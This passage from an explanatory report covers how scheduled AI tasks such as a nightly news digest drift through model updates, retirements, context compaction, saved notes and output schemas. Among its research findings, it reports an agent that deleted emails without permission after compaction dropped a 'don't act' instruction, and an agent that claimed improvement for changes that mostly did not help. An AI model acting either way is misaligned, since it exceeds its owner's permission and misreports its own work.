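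To find out why judgements had flipped, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the Gemini Flash models' old and new reasoning. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31.3%). With the rubric, the most common fault was marking slightly relevant passages as irrelevant (33.3%), and in another 18.3% of cases the final grade contradicted the model's own reasoning. These categories are approximate, because the model that assigned them was one of those under study and people checked only 50 cases. Still, broken formatting accounted for only 4.6% of the flips with the direct prompt and none with the rubric, so checking the output's structure would have missed nearly all of them.

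A few of the flips may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on the 2019 collection, and the average score hardly changed. But flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so this doesn't show how often individual judgements changed between runs. Ordinary variation could explain part of a flip rate as low as 2.3%, but not a rate of 28%.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict which items would flip, using five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while signals comparing the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best in every case, and most need access to the model's internal values, which commercial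 services don't provide. The owner of a digest therefore has to compare the two versions on the task's own material.

### Version changes that the owner doesn't make

The update that made output less skimmable in Yang and colleagues' tests reached some tasks through an alias. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Does choosing GPT4o as a model for an Open AI assistant always...* said the gpt-4o alias moved from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one after more than a month.

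Some model names refer to a model that the provider updates in place. OpenAI announced on February 10, 2026, that it was updating GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. The new version had a more measured tone and put the most important information first more reliably. This changed the default structure of its responses, so a digest whose prompt asked for chronological order, or didn't specify an order, could have come out differently the next morning.

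In June 2025, a research manager at OpenAI said that the company never silently changes its API models, except for chatgpt-4o-latest (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenAI's endpoints hourly and found no changes, which is consistent with the manager's statement for dated snapshots.

In a consumer product, the provider may choose the model for the user. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations and projects switch to newer models by default. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions, also switch automatically. A scheduled task attached to an existing conversation would presumably move with it and keep its old prompt. No run would fail, so the first sign would be a change in the output. OpenAI's *What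 to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect workflows.

A fallback model can have the same effect. When an OpenClaw job's first-choice model is retired, every run uses the fallback, so a model meant for occasional outages permanently replaces the original.

### When a version shuts down

A task that names its model in an API request normally stops working when the provider retires that model, unless the task has a fallback. The notice periods below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and, for Google, Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026).

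| Provider and type of model | Notice before shutdown |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least six months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least three months |
| OpenAI, preview | May be as short as two weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days |
| Google Gemini, generally available | An "earliest" shutdown date, published in advance |
| Google Gemini, preview | At least two weeks |

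OpenAI can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027, giving users three months' notice instead of six. Its list doesn't include a reason. Tschisgale and Wulff used one of these snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for their physics problem, so nobody will be able to repeat their experiment through OpenAI's standard API after the shutdown.

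An alias doesn't protect a task from its model's retirement. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 stopped working along with the dated name instead of being redirected to Sonnet 4.6 or 5. OpenAI will likewise shut down both gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11.

Many owners learn of a model's retirement only after it has shut down. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and matched 3,933 of them to a model that had already shut down. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The median move came 39 days after shutdown, long enough for a failed daily digest to miss 39 editions.

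Not all of these applications had been failing. Of the late moves that two human coders confirmed, 40% were repairs to a working product, while 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault. The sample includes only projects that somebody eventually updated, so it omits abandoned ones.

Kim argues that longer notice would help. Owners made 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models after shutdown, on notice of 60 to 114 days. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, 13% of moves came after shutdown. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, because it was a whole interface, and that probably encouraged people to plan ahead. Among four OpenAI models with about six months' notice, the share of moves made after shutdown ranged from 59% to 97%, so even six months evidently doesn't help owners who haven't seen the notice.

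Anthropic emails customers who use a model on its own API about the model's retirement, but tells those on cloud platforms not to rely on an email. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google Cloud services set their own retirement dates. Emails can also fail to reach the right person. Kim mentions accounts that belong to a contractor, and several projects learned of a retirement from a 404 error.

The 404 error is clear if it reaches someone. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make, warned that saved workflows using the retired models would fail when run. In about 8% of the moves that Kim's coders confirmed, however, the application had hidden the error. Some programs instead returned an apology, an empty result or demonstration data, and one that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A digest built this way could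 keep arriving every morning with no real content, much like the invented platform crisis in Wu's assistant.

Most projects fixed the problem by changing only the model's name. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or tests. An owner who changes just the name gets the digest back but may not notice for some time that its layout or choice of stories has changed.

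### Pinning a version

Pinning means naming one fixed snapshot in every request. It stops an alias from moving the task to a new version and keeps the defaults the prompt depends on. It also makes faults easier to trace, since an owner who changes the version on a known date can compare the digests before and after. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the hardware and software that serve the model.

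A pinned snapshot also has a limited life. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name, Sonnet 4 lasted 13 months and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. The GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 will have lasted 29 months. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports having to change models roughly every 12 months. Pinning therefore replaces several small changes at unknown times with one larger change at a known time.

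Replacing a retired model can be a larger change than a single upgrade because it can skip versions. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement for Claude Opus 4.5, which retires on January 22, 2027, and four other Opus versions came out between them. A prompt moved straight to Opus 5.5 is affected by all the differences in defaults at once. Moving the task to each new version would have introduced them a few at a time, but the task would have needed checking five times.

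The replacement model may also reject the old request. Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and the API version of October 21, 2026, rejects the setting altogether. A digest pinned to Opus 4.5 at temperature 0.2 would fail with an error after moving to Opus 5.5 until its owner removed the setting. The owner would also lose one way to reduce variation between runs. Anthropic suggests using the prompt to guide the model instead.

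Adapting the prompt can take much longer than changing a setting. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), engineers at IBM Japan, estimate that it takes as much work as writing a prompt for a new application. They did not measure this, and the estimate seems high for a prompt that produces a short digest. It is more plausible for a prompt with dozens of rules, each added to correct some tendency of the old model.

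Staying on an old version also means missing improvements. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 wrote better code than the March one, so an owner who added one line to strip the extra marks would have gained from the update. For a digest that one person reads every morning, it is reasonable to follow the provider's current model, because the reader will notice a bad change and can adjust the prompt.

Pinning the model version is the better choice when a program parses the output or nobody reads it closely, provided the owner tracks the version's shutdown date. On OpenAI's API, a small script can check this date without calling a model, because the list of models has a field for it. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually a year after release.

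The notice period is also the last chance to run the old and new versions side by side. Over 60 days, a daily task run on both versions produces about 60 pairs of outputs from the same news, enough to reveal a lost heading or a different choice of stories before the switch. After the shutdown, the owner can compare new digests only with saved ones from earlier days.

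## What carries over from one run to the next

A task can change from week to week even when its model snapshot and prompt stay the same, because the model may also read earlier digests, a summary of them, or notes it saved after a previous run. How the owner sets up the sessions determines how much of this reaches the next run.

| Design | What the model reads besides today's instruction | What can carry over |
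|---|---|---|
| Fresh session each time | Standing files, such as the agent's operating instructions | Changes to those files |
| One continuing session | Earlier runs and chats, or a summary of them | Layout, omissions, corrections and stray messages |
| Fresh session with saved notes | Whatever an earlier run or a program saved | Facts and mistakes in the notes |

A continuing session, like the one OpenClaw's heartbeat uses, carries over the whole conversation, including unrelated messages such as the watchdog alert that confused Wu's assistant.

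### How an omission becomes a pattern

Suppose the eight-section digest runs in one continuing session, and its prompt asks for "the usual morning digest" without listing the sections. One failed connection could then change the digest for good:

1. On day 10 the calendar connection fails, and the model leaves out the calendar section.
2. On day 11 the connection works again, but the most recent digest in the context has seven sections, and the model copies it.
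3. By day 14 the last four digests all lack a calendar. The owner hasn't complained, so the history suggests that seven sections are what the owner wants.
4. The history grows too long, and the software replaces it with a summary that describes a digest with seven sections.
5. After that, nothing in the context mentions a calendar.

A one-time limit on scope can carry over to later runs in the same way. If the owner asks for "only the urgent items" on a busy Tuesday, a later summary may record that request as a standing rule.

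A short calculation shows how imitation could affect a month of digests. Suppose each section has a 2% chance of disappearing on any day, as in the earlier example, but a section that was missing yesterday has only a 10% chance of returning today. In the long run, each section is missing on this share of days:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 17%

In fresh sessions the share would stay at 2%. In the continuing session, the chance of a complete digest would fall from 85% on the first day to 44% after a week and 30% after two weeks, then level off at about 23%. The first few weeks would look like steady decay, although the daily chances of losing and regaining a section never change.

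### Formats after long coding sessions

Some of the best evidence on how a long history affects a model's output comes from coding. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 29 donors for *CONTEXTECHO*. They copied each session at several points, asked a model a question in the copy, then discarded the copy so that no question could affect a later one. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

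Some questions tested whether the model still answered like a neutral assistant. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model answered that it had no preferences after filler but chose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3, with 3 for a fully neutral assistant. On one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler.

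A second test matters more to a digest's owner. It asked for one command with no introduction or formatting marks. Across three sessions, four Claude models followed this format less often after real history than after filler, by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, but several wrote far longer replies. The persona score is a poor predictor of these problems. Claude Opus 4.1's persona barely changed, but its compliance with the format fell by 17.5 points.

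It also mattered how exact the instruction was. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to reply without a preamble, its replies were about 14 times as long after the coding session as after filler. When they told it to return one specific word or JSON object, its replies were not longer after the coding session than after filler.

Compaction did not reliably undo the change in persona. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average gap between real history and filler changed by only 0.03 points. The gap also appeared early in a session, at the first step for one model, and then shrank slightly, whereas gradual decay would have widened it. So a digest attached to an old chat could have an odd format from its first day.

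One corrective exchange of about 78 tokens greatly improved persona scores. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it an example of a bare command. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 and was still near the top of the scale about 100 messages later. Stating the same instructions twice, before the history and again just before the question, worked equally well.

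The effect on formats was weaker. On four strict formats, including a table and a JSON object, the model passed 82.1% of the time without the corrective exchange and 90.2% with it. An unrelated exchange about converting units raised the rate to 89.4%, so any short, tidy exchange may have a similar effect. The gain from the corrective exchange was 12.9 points immediately afterwards but only 3.3 points about 100 messages later. The gain narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.073). Most failures occurred because the model wrapped correct output in code marks, as GPT-4 did in June 2023.

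If a tidy example improves the next reply, a bad one could plausibly make it worse. The calendar example rests on this assumption, which Ding and colleagues did not test directly. For a recurring task, their results support putting a short example of the right format in every run's prompt, because a correction made once may wear off.

The comparison of 23 models uses a single Claude Code session, as do most of the format results, with two more sessions as a check. Models from other companies were reading a transcript that Claude had written, so their results don't show how they would respond to their own history. Across all 57 sessions, the average persona gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, depending on which of five judge models scored it. The command test avoids this problem because a simple program checks the format. Newer models also differ widely, with a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus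 5 and about zero for GPT-6. Ding and colleagues note that newer models often follow strict formats almost perfectly.

### What compaction leaves out

When a history gets long, most agents summarise it (compaction), though some software, such as ReLiveGym's, deletes the oldest part instead. How often compaction happens depends mainly on the schedule. Suppose a context holds 400,000 tokens, the software compacts it at 90%, and each run adds 5,000 tokens. A daily digest would first be compacted after 72 days. A heartbeat that runs every half hour would first be compacted after 36 hours, and then about 20 times a month.

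The scheduler sends the task's prompt on every run, so compaction is unlikely to remove it. Compaction is more likely to remove corrections the owner made in conversation, such as "stop including price rumours".

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such an instruction disappears. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens the software compacted the history, and the agent received a scripted message to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

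The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was lost (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session that the researchers describe in detail, the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent would read a repeated instruction alongside a description that calls for deletion.

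*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) explains that an agent rarely notices such a loss because it doesn't know what the summary left out and so has little reason to look for it. The paper also points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in a new voice, which can change what seems settled or important. Summaries can also add things. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary. Hermes puts a notice above each summary telling the agent to treat it as background and not as instructions.

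In a wider test, Wang and colleagues planted 15 different constraints in long chat, tool-use and research histories. The compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. They kept more when the history was short, when the constraint came near the end, and when its wording marked it as important. On one set of histories, one method kept 38% of the constraints with that wording, up from 24% without it.

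Results from real sessions look better than those of Wang and colleagues. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) checked 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. The difference probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller open models and often planted a constraint in an unrelated history, whereas the real users were steering work in progress.

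The type of instruction made a large difference in the real sessions:

| Type of instruction | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave out or not touch | 36.8% |

A digest that loses instructions in these proportions would still arrive every morning with news about the right companies, but it would again include the price rumours its owner had excluded. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries discard specific numbers and exceptions before general statements, so a price watch might keep running without the threshold its owner had set.

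Compaction often does no visible harm to the main task. When Salle and colleagues varied its starting point from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. These agents could reread their own files to check their progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A summary can even help. In one search from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the agent had found no answer after 145 rounds, when compaction took place. Agents continuing from 11 of 12 different summaries then mostly succeeded, in a median of 14 actions, compared with 49 for the agent that continued with the full history.

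### Do the losses add up?

If an instruction has a 97% chance of surviving each compaction, and the losses are independent, its chance of surviving 30 is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The half-hourly heartbeat would reach 30 compactions in about six and a half weeks. This calculation assumes that the thirtieth compaction is as likely to lose the instruction as the first. Two experiments can test this assumption.

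*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) used 20 real sets of agent instructions from public GitHub repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 halved the length of each set in five successive rounds, with a prompt that asked it to keep every safety rule word for word. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against cheating through long programming tasks in which each summary replaced the whole history. The last column of the table below shows what would have remained if every compaction had been as damaging as the first.

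| Experiment | Compactions | Rules kept | Expected at the first round's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| | 5 | 10% | 4% |
| Salle and colleagues | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| | 10 | 36% | 3% |
| | 15 | 20% | 0.4% |
| | 30 | 12% | under 0.01% |

The assumption fails in both experiments, because the first compaction does far more damage than later ones. One likely reason is that some instructions are much more likely to be lost than others. If 10% of instructions have a 70% chance of surviving each compaction and the rest always survive, the average survival at the first compaction is again 97%. But after 30 compactions about 90% of the instructions remain, instead of 40%, because only the vulnerable 10% have been lost.

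Neither experiment gives a rate that an owner could apply to a digest. Halving the text five times leaves about 3% of it, which is harsher than ordinary compaction. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cut off any output that exceeded the limit, which may have removed some rules. The figures from Salle and colleagues combine models that behave very differently. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73. Few runs went beyond 28 compactions, so the last row is the least certain.

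Theoretical work predicts that losses grow with repeated compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each compaction works on the output of the last one and can only discard more. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the task itself will rise faster than linearly with the number of compactions, and adds that no existing benchmark can test this. The number of lost rules rises more slowly than predicted for task errors, but an agent may lose a rule and still do the task correctly, so this doesn't settle the prediction.

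A task's output is worth checking soon after its first compaction. The owner can also keep important instructions from being summarized. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's constraints in a separate list and add the list to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the rules in advance and copied them unchanged, and 96% survived five rounds. For a recurring task, writing each correction into the saved prompt is even simpler.

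### Notes that help, and notes that mislead

Saved notes avoid the need for a long history, and they can considerably improve an agent's performance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which an agent writes one to three short lessons after each practice task. The system merges duplicates into guidelines and gives these to the agent on later tasks. The researchers tested it on 168 tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and music.

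Guidelines helped both models. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, but the evidence for this is much weaker. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the tasks without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191 of its own. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and 55.4% with about 29 selected from them. The difference between its full set and the selected subset is seven tasks. The researchers treat differences below about five tasks as noise, and they chose the subset using the same tasks they tested it on.

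When the system condensed the lessons in DeepSeek's notes into 12 rules, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.9. Many of the useful lessons had come up only once, so a summary was likely to drop them.

A note can make every later run miss results. In one example, an agent had a guideline to keep fetching pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Several practice tasks had produced the same guideline, so the system counted it as well supported. In a news digest, such a note would reduce coverage every day without causing an error.

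Jayaram and colleagues corrected the guideline by hand. They now say they would not run an unattended memory loop without some way to tell whether a note is correct or recent. Their tests also had easier conditions than most recurring tasks, because every practice task was clearly graded pass or fail and the guidelines stayed fixed during the test. A digest is seldom graded, and its notes may grow every day. Saving notes can also fail silently. An early test of memory in one IBM product showed no significant benefit, and the team later found that a bug had kept the agent from saving anything new.

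Without an outside check, an agent may approve its own bad changes. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. Each trial had six rounds, and every approved version became the starting point for the next round. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its changes left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them.

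| Who approved each change | Average sign-ups at their peak | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the page | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| A program that measured sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The page began at about 33 sign-ups. In one trial where the agent approved its own work, three good changes raised sign-ups to 104, and then three plausible additions, including a customer's testimonial, lowered them to 91. Sign-ups in the third row can't fall because the program rejected every change that did not increase them.

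This was a small pilot with three trials in each row, and a formula generated the sign-ups. On a second task, with five requirements anyone could check on the page, the stronger model approved no useless changes. A model can therefore probably judge whether a digest has eight sections with working headings, but readers should judge whether this week's notes made it more useful. An agent that rewrites its own instructions after each run needs that outside judgement most, because one bad edit affects every later run.

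### The 42% fall in *Agent Drift*

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects a much larger decline, with the task success of drifting agents falling by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. The projection is based on 847 simulated workflows, not on observations of deployed agents.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath combines 12 measures into a stability index and compares workflows that score below 0.70 with those that score above 0.85. The index includes new kinds of error and how often people have to step in, so we would expect low-scoring workflows to complete fewer tasks. The 42% doesn't show how much an average agent would lose over time.

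In Rath's simulation, drift speeds up as the interactions continue, and periodic summaries cut it by about half. The 57 real coding sessions showed neither effect, since persona changed early and compaction made little difference. The sessions don't refute the simulation, because the two works measure different things, but the sessions are the better guide to what happens in practice. Some of Rath's measures, such as output length and the order of the agent's tool calls, would still be worth recording for a real task.

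### Memory or a fresh start

Some recurring tasks need memory. Without it, a news digest can repeat a story it reported yesterday, and a price watch has no earlier price to compare with the current one. Experience with the same task can also improve the work. Ding and colleagues gave an agent either the real history of a session or an unrelated one, then measured how closely its next tool call matched the one in the original session. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real history improved the match by 0.32 when it concerned the same kind of task and by 0.02 when it did not. These figures come from only seven and ten comparisons, respectively.

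The main advantage of a fresh start is that a mistake usually lasts only one run. The runs are also closer to independent, so it is easier to tell chance from drift, and the owner can rerun a bad digest under nearly the same conditions. Memory also costs money because the agent rereads it at every step. DeepSeek's full set of guidelines increased its token use by 78%.

For most digests and watches, a fresh session that reads a few saved facts is the better compromise. Ordinary code can save the time of the last successful run, the links already sent and the latest price. The model can then avoid repeats and notice changes without seeing yesterday's layout and copying it. The code can delete links after a month, which keeps the list short enough that it never needs to be summarized. It should add a link only after delivery succeeds, because otherwise a story from a failed digest would be recorded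 as sent and never reach the reader.

Preferences, unlike facts, belong in the prompt, where the owner can see and edit them. If the agent writes its own notes, each should include the date and the reason for it, so that somebody can later tell a lasting rule from a workaround for a one-time problem.

An owner who suspects that something has carried over can run the task three times in clean sessions on the same morning. If all three digests have a calendar section and the continuing session's digest doesn't, that session's history is the likely cause. Starting a new session should then restore the section, unless the agent has saved the same mistake in a file that every session reads.

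## Output schemas and regression tests for a nightly digest

A task with a pinned model and clean sessions can still produce an incomplete digest, so its owner needs checks that don't depend on somebody reading every word. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a simple one. Agentao is software that lets a host program limit what an agent may do, and one of its examples is a digest that a scheduler starts with nobody watching. The agent gets a new folder for each date, writes the digest to a file there, and must end its last message with exactly one line like this:

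```
RESULT: {"path": "digest.md", "items": 12}
```

A small program called the runner reads the line and gives the scheduler a record with the status, date, file name and item count. The run fails with an error if the agent can't finish, tries something it isn't allowed to do, uses up its allotted steps or omits the line. The scheduler can then retry the run or alert somebody. A run counts as a failure until the line arrives, whereas "Succeeded" in Claude Code means only that the session ended without a reported failure.

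The model writes the item count, though. If the file contains three stories and the line gives 12, the runner as described would accept it. Ordinary code can count the stories, but a correct count doesn't show whether the agent read all its sources. Jin, Jiao and Tong did not measure how often agents get the line wrong.

### From one line to a schema

A more useful record would also give the period, the sources and, on an empty night, the reason. Suppose the digest runs at 22:00 and covers 20 sources. Its output schema could require these fields in JSON, a text format for labelled data:

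| Field | Required content |
|---|---|
| period | Start and end times |
| sources | For each source: its name, a status of "ok" or "failed", and the number of articles received |
| items | For each story: section, title, link and date |
| empty_reason | "no_new_articles", "nothing_relevant" or "sources_failed", or null if there are stories |

A prompt can ask for this structure, but the model may still forget a field. Constrained decoding prevents that by excluding every token that would break the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure, which repeats for each token:

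1. Software works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens may come next.
2. The model scores all possible tokens as usual.
3. The software removes the tokens that aren't allowed.
4. It draws one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so the software divides each by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens:

p′(token) = p(token) / Z if the schema allows the token, and 0 otherwise

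Suppose the model is about to write a source's status, and each possible status is a single token:

| Status | Model's probability | After removing "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| ok | 60% | 80% |
| failed | 15% | 20% |
| partial | 25% | 0% |

"Partial" is accurate when the source returns only some of its articles, and removing it from the allowed values makes a misleading "ok" more likely. A schema therefore needs a value for every situation that can arise, including "unknown".

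Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that constrained decoding always produces valid JSON with the required fields. But services support only part of the schema language. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on almost 10,000 real schemas, and the best system handled twice as many as the worst. The commercial systems generally handled the fewest, but their output rarely violated a schema they had accepted.

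According to AWS, a schema on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, can't set a minimum or maximum for a number or limit the length of a text. Bedrock accepts default values but doesn't enforce them. If summaries must be 300 characters or fewer, ordinary code has to check the length afterwards.

### Does enforcing a schema make the content worse?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes a model less accurate. Any loss could come from the request itself, which changes how the model writes, or from software that enforces the format by removing tokens the model could otherwise choose. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects in *The Format Tax* by giving six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt asked for one, and 55.7% when the software also enforced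 it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. The remaining outputs were probably invalid because some reached a length limit before they were complete.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three open models. Asking for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two works agree fairly well on Qwen3-8B, the only model they share, since Lee and colleagues also found that enforcement lowered its accuracy by only about two points. The disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of models, especially Llama.

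Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement with a short proof. Suppose that a question has one right answer, the schema allows it, and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Removing tokens never removes the next token of the right answer, and dividing by Z, which is at most 1, can't lower that token's probability. For an answer of T tokens:

P(right answer, with schema) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(right answer)

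In the status example, the probability of "ok" rises from 60% to 80%, which helps if "ok" is right. If "partial" is right, the proof doesn't apply, because the schema excludes it. The proof also doesn't cover a model that reasons less well when it has to reason inside a JSON field.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. Rules about the content of an answer, such as "exactly four letters", helped more consistently than rules about its form, with gains of up to 17.4%.

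In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found large losses in three very small models, each with fewer than two billion parameters. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. This conflicts with the proof less than it seems to, because without enforcement many right answers were in records that software couldn't use, which Nguyen and colleagues would count as wrong. The share of outputs that were both right and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

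Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the software enforced the schema, although every entry fit the schema both times. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. Removing invalid tokens can't be the cause, because the model already wrote valid entries without enforcement, so the software would have had almost nothing to remove. Something else probably differed. The prompt may have changed, or the decoder may have allowed only one order or spacing of the fields.

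A digest that uses a recent commercial model is less of a worry. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy on average with JSON, even when it was enforced. Other formats are riskier, since GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics with enforced XML.

Requiring a format can also make a digest's prose worse. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write directly in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, a judge model's scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The scores fell by 0.5 to 7.0 points when the models wrote freely first and converted the text afterwards. Ray also recommends solving the task first and formatting the result later. For a digest, one call could choose and summarise the stories and another could put them into the schema. This roughly doubles the number of tokens. The second call could also drop a story,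 so ordinary code should compare the number of stories before and after it.

For most owners, a valid record with wrong content is the bigger risk. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from text into JSON. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the correct ones, and 46.9% of its records were entirely right. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong where the record should say "American". Even so, passing a schema check is weak evidence that the content is right.

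### A valid digest that leaves out half its sources

The record below satisfies the digest's schema, with some entries left out here for space:

```
{
  "period": {"start": "2026-12-02T22:00Z", "end": "2026-12-03T22:00Z"},
  "sources": [
    {"name": "source-01", "status": "ok", "received": 9},
    (eight more entries)
    {"name": "source-10", "status": "ok", "received": 7}
  ],
  "items": [ (12 stories) ],
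  "empty_reason": null
}
```

The owner's list has 20 sources, but the schema requires a list of sources without specifying which ones. The software may have cut off the file of addresses after the tenth line. The reader gets 12 well-written stories and has no reason to suspect that any sources are missing.

Singh and colleagues use a measure called path recall that would reveal this fault. It is the share of the expected fields that are present, and here it would be 0.5 for the list of sources. But it compares positions rather than names, so a list that gave the same ten sources twice would score 1. A digest needs checks on the names and values themselves, which ordinary code can do without a model:

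| Check | Fault that it catches |
|---|---|
| The source names match the owner's list | Ten missing sources |
| Each status and article count matches the log of requests | An "ok" for a source that never responded |
| The period begins where the last delivered digest ended | A gap after a missed night |
| Every link belongs to a downloaded article with a date in the period | Invented or old stories |
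| "empty_reason" is null whenever there are stories, and "nothing_relevant" appears only if every source responded | A failed search that looks like a quiet night |

It is better still to have ordinary code write the period and sources from its own log, as it should for a task that often has nothing to report.

The model may still use only articles from the first ten sources after the code has downloaded articles from all 20. The list of sources would be complete and every link genuine, so neither would reveal the omission. Counting the sources that supplied a story wouldn't help much, because if each source normally supplies one on half of all nights, about ten of the 20 will be absent from an ordinary digest.

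To catch missing articles, code can number them, and the schema can require the model to return "keep" or "skip" for each number. Code can then check that every number appears exactly once. The model may still skip an important story, but the output will show that it did. The schema can also restrict the numbers to those of the night's articles, like the content rules that helped in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Code can then look up each title, link and date by number, so the model can't alter them.

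If one of 20 sources fails, the digest can still go out with a line at the top noting the failure, but if half fail, the run should count as failed and send no completion signal. The owner should test this check by deleting ten sources from a test copy. Wu's audits missed the first 15 incidents mainly because no check covered the faults, so the owner should add a check after each new kind of failure.

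### Seven Claude models and 25 prompts

These checks apply to one digest at a time. Before changing the model, an owner also wants to test how the new version will behave over many nights. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran a small test of this kind on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts for login code, data validation and structured output such as JSON, and ran each one three to five times.

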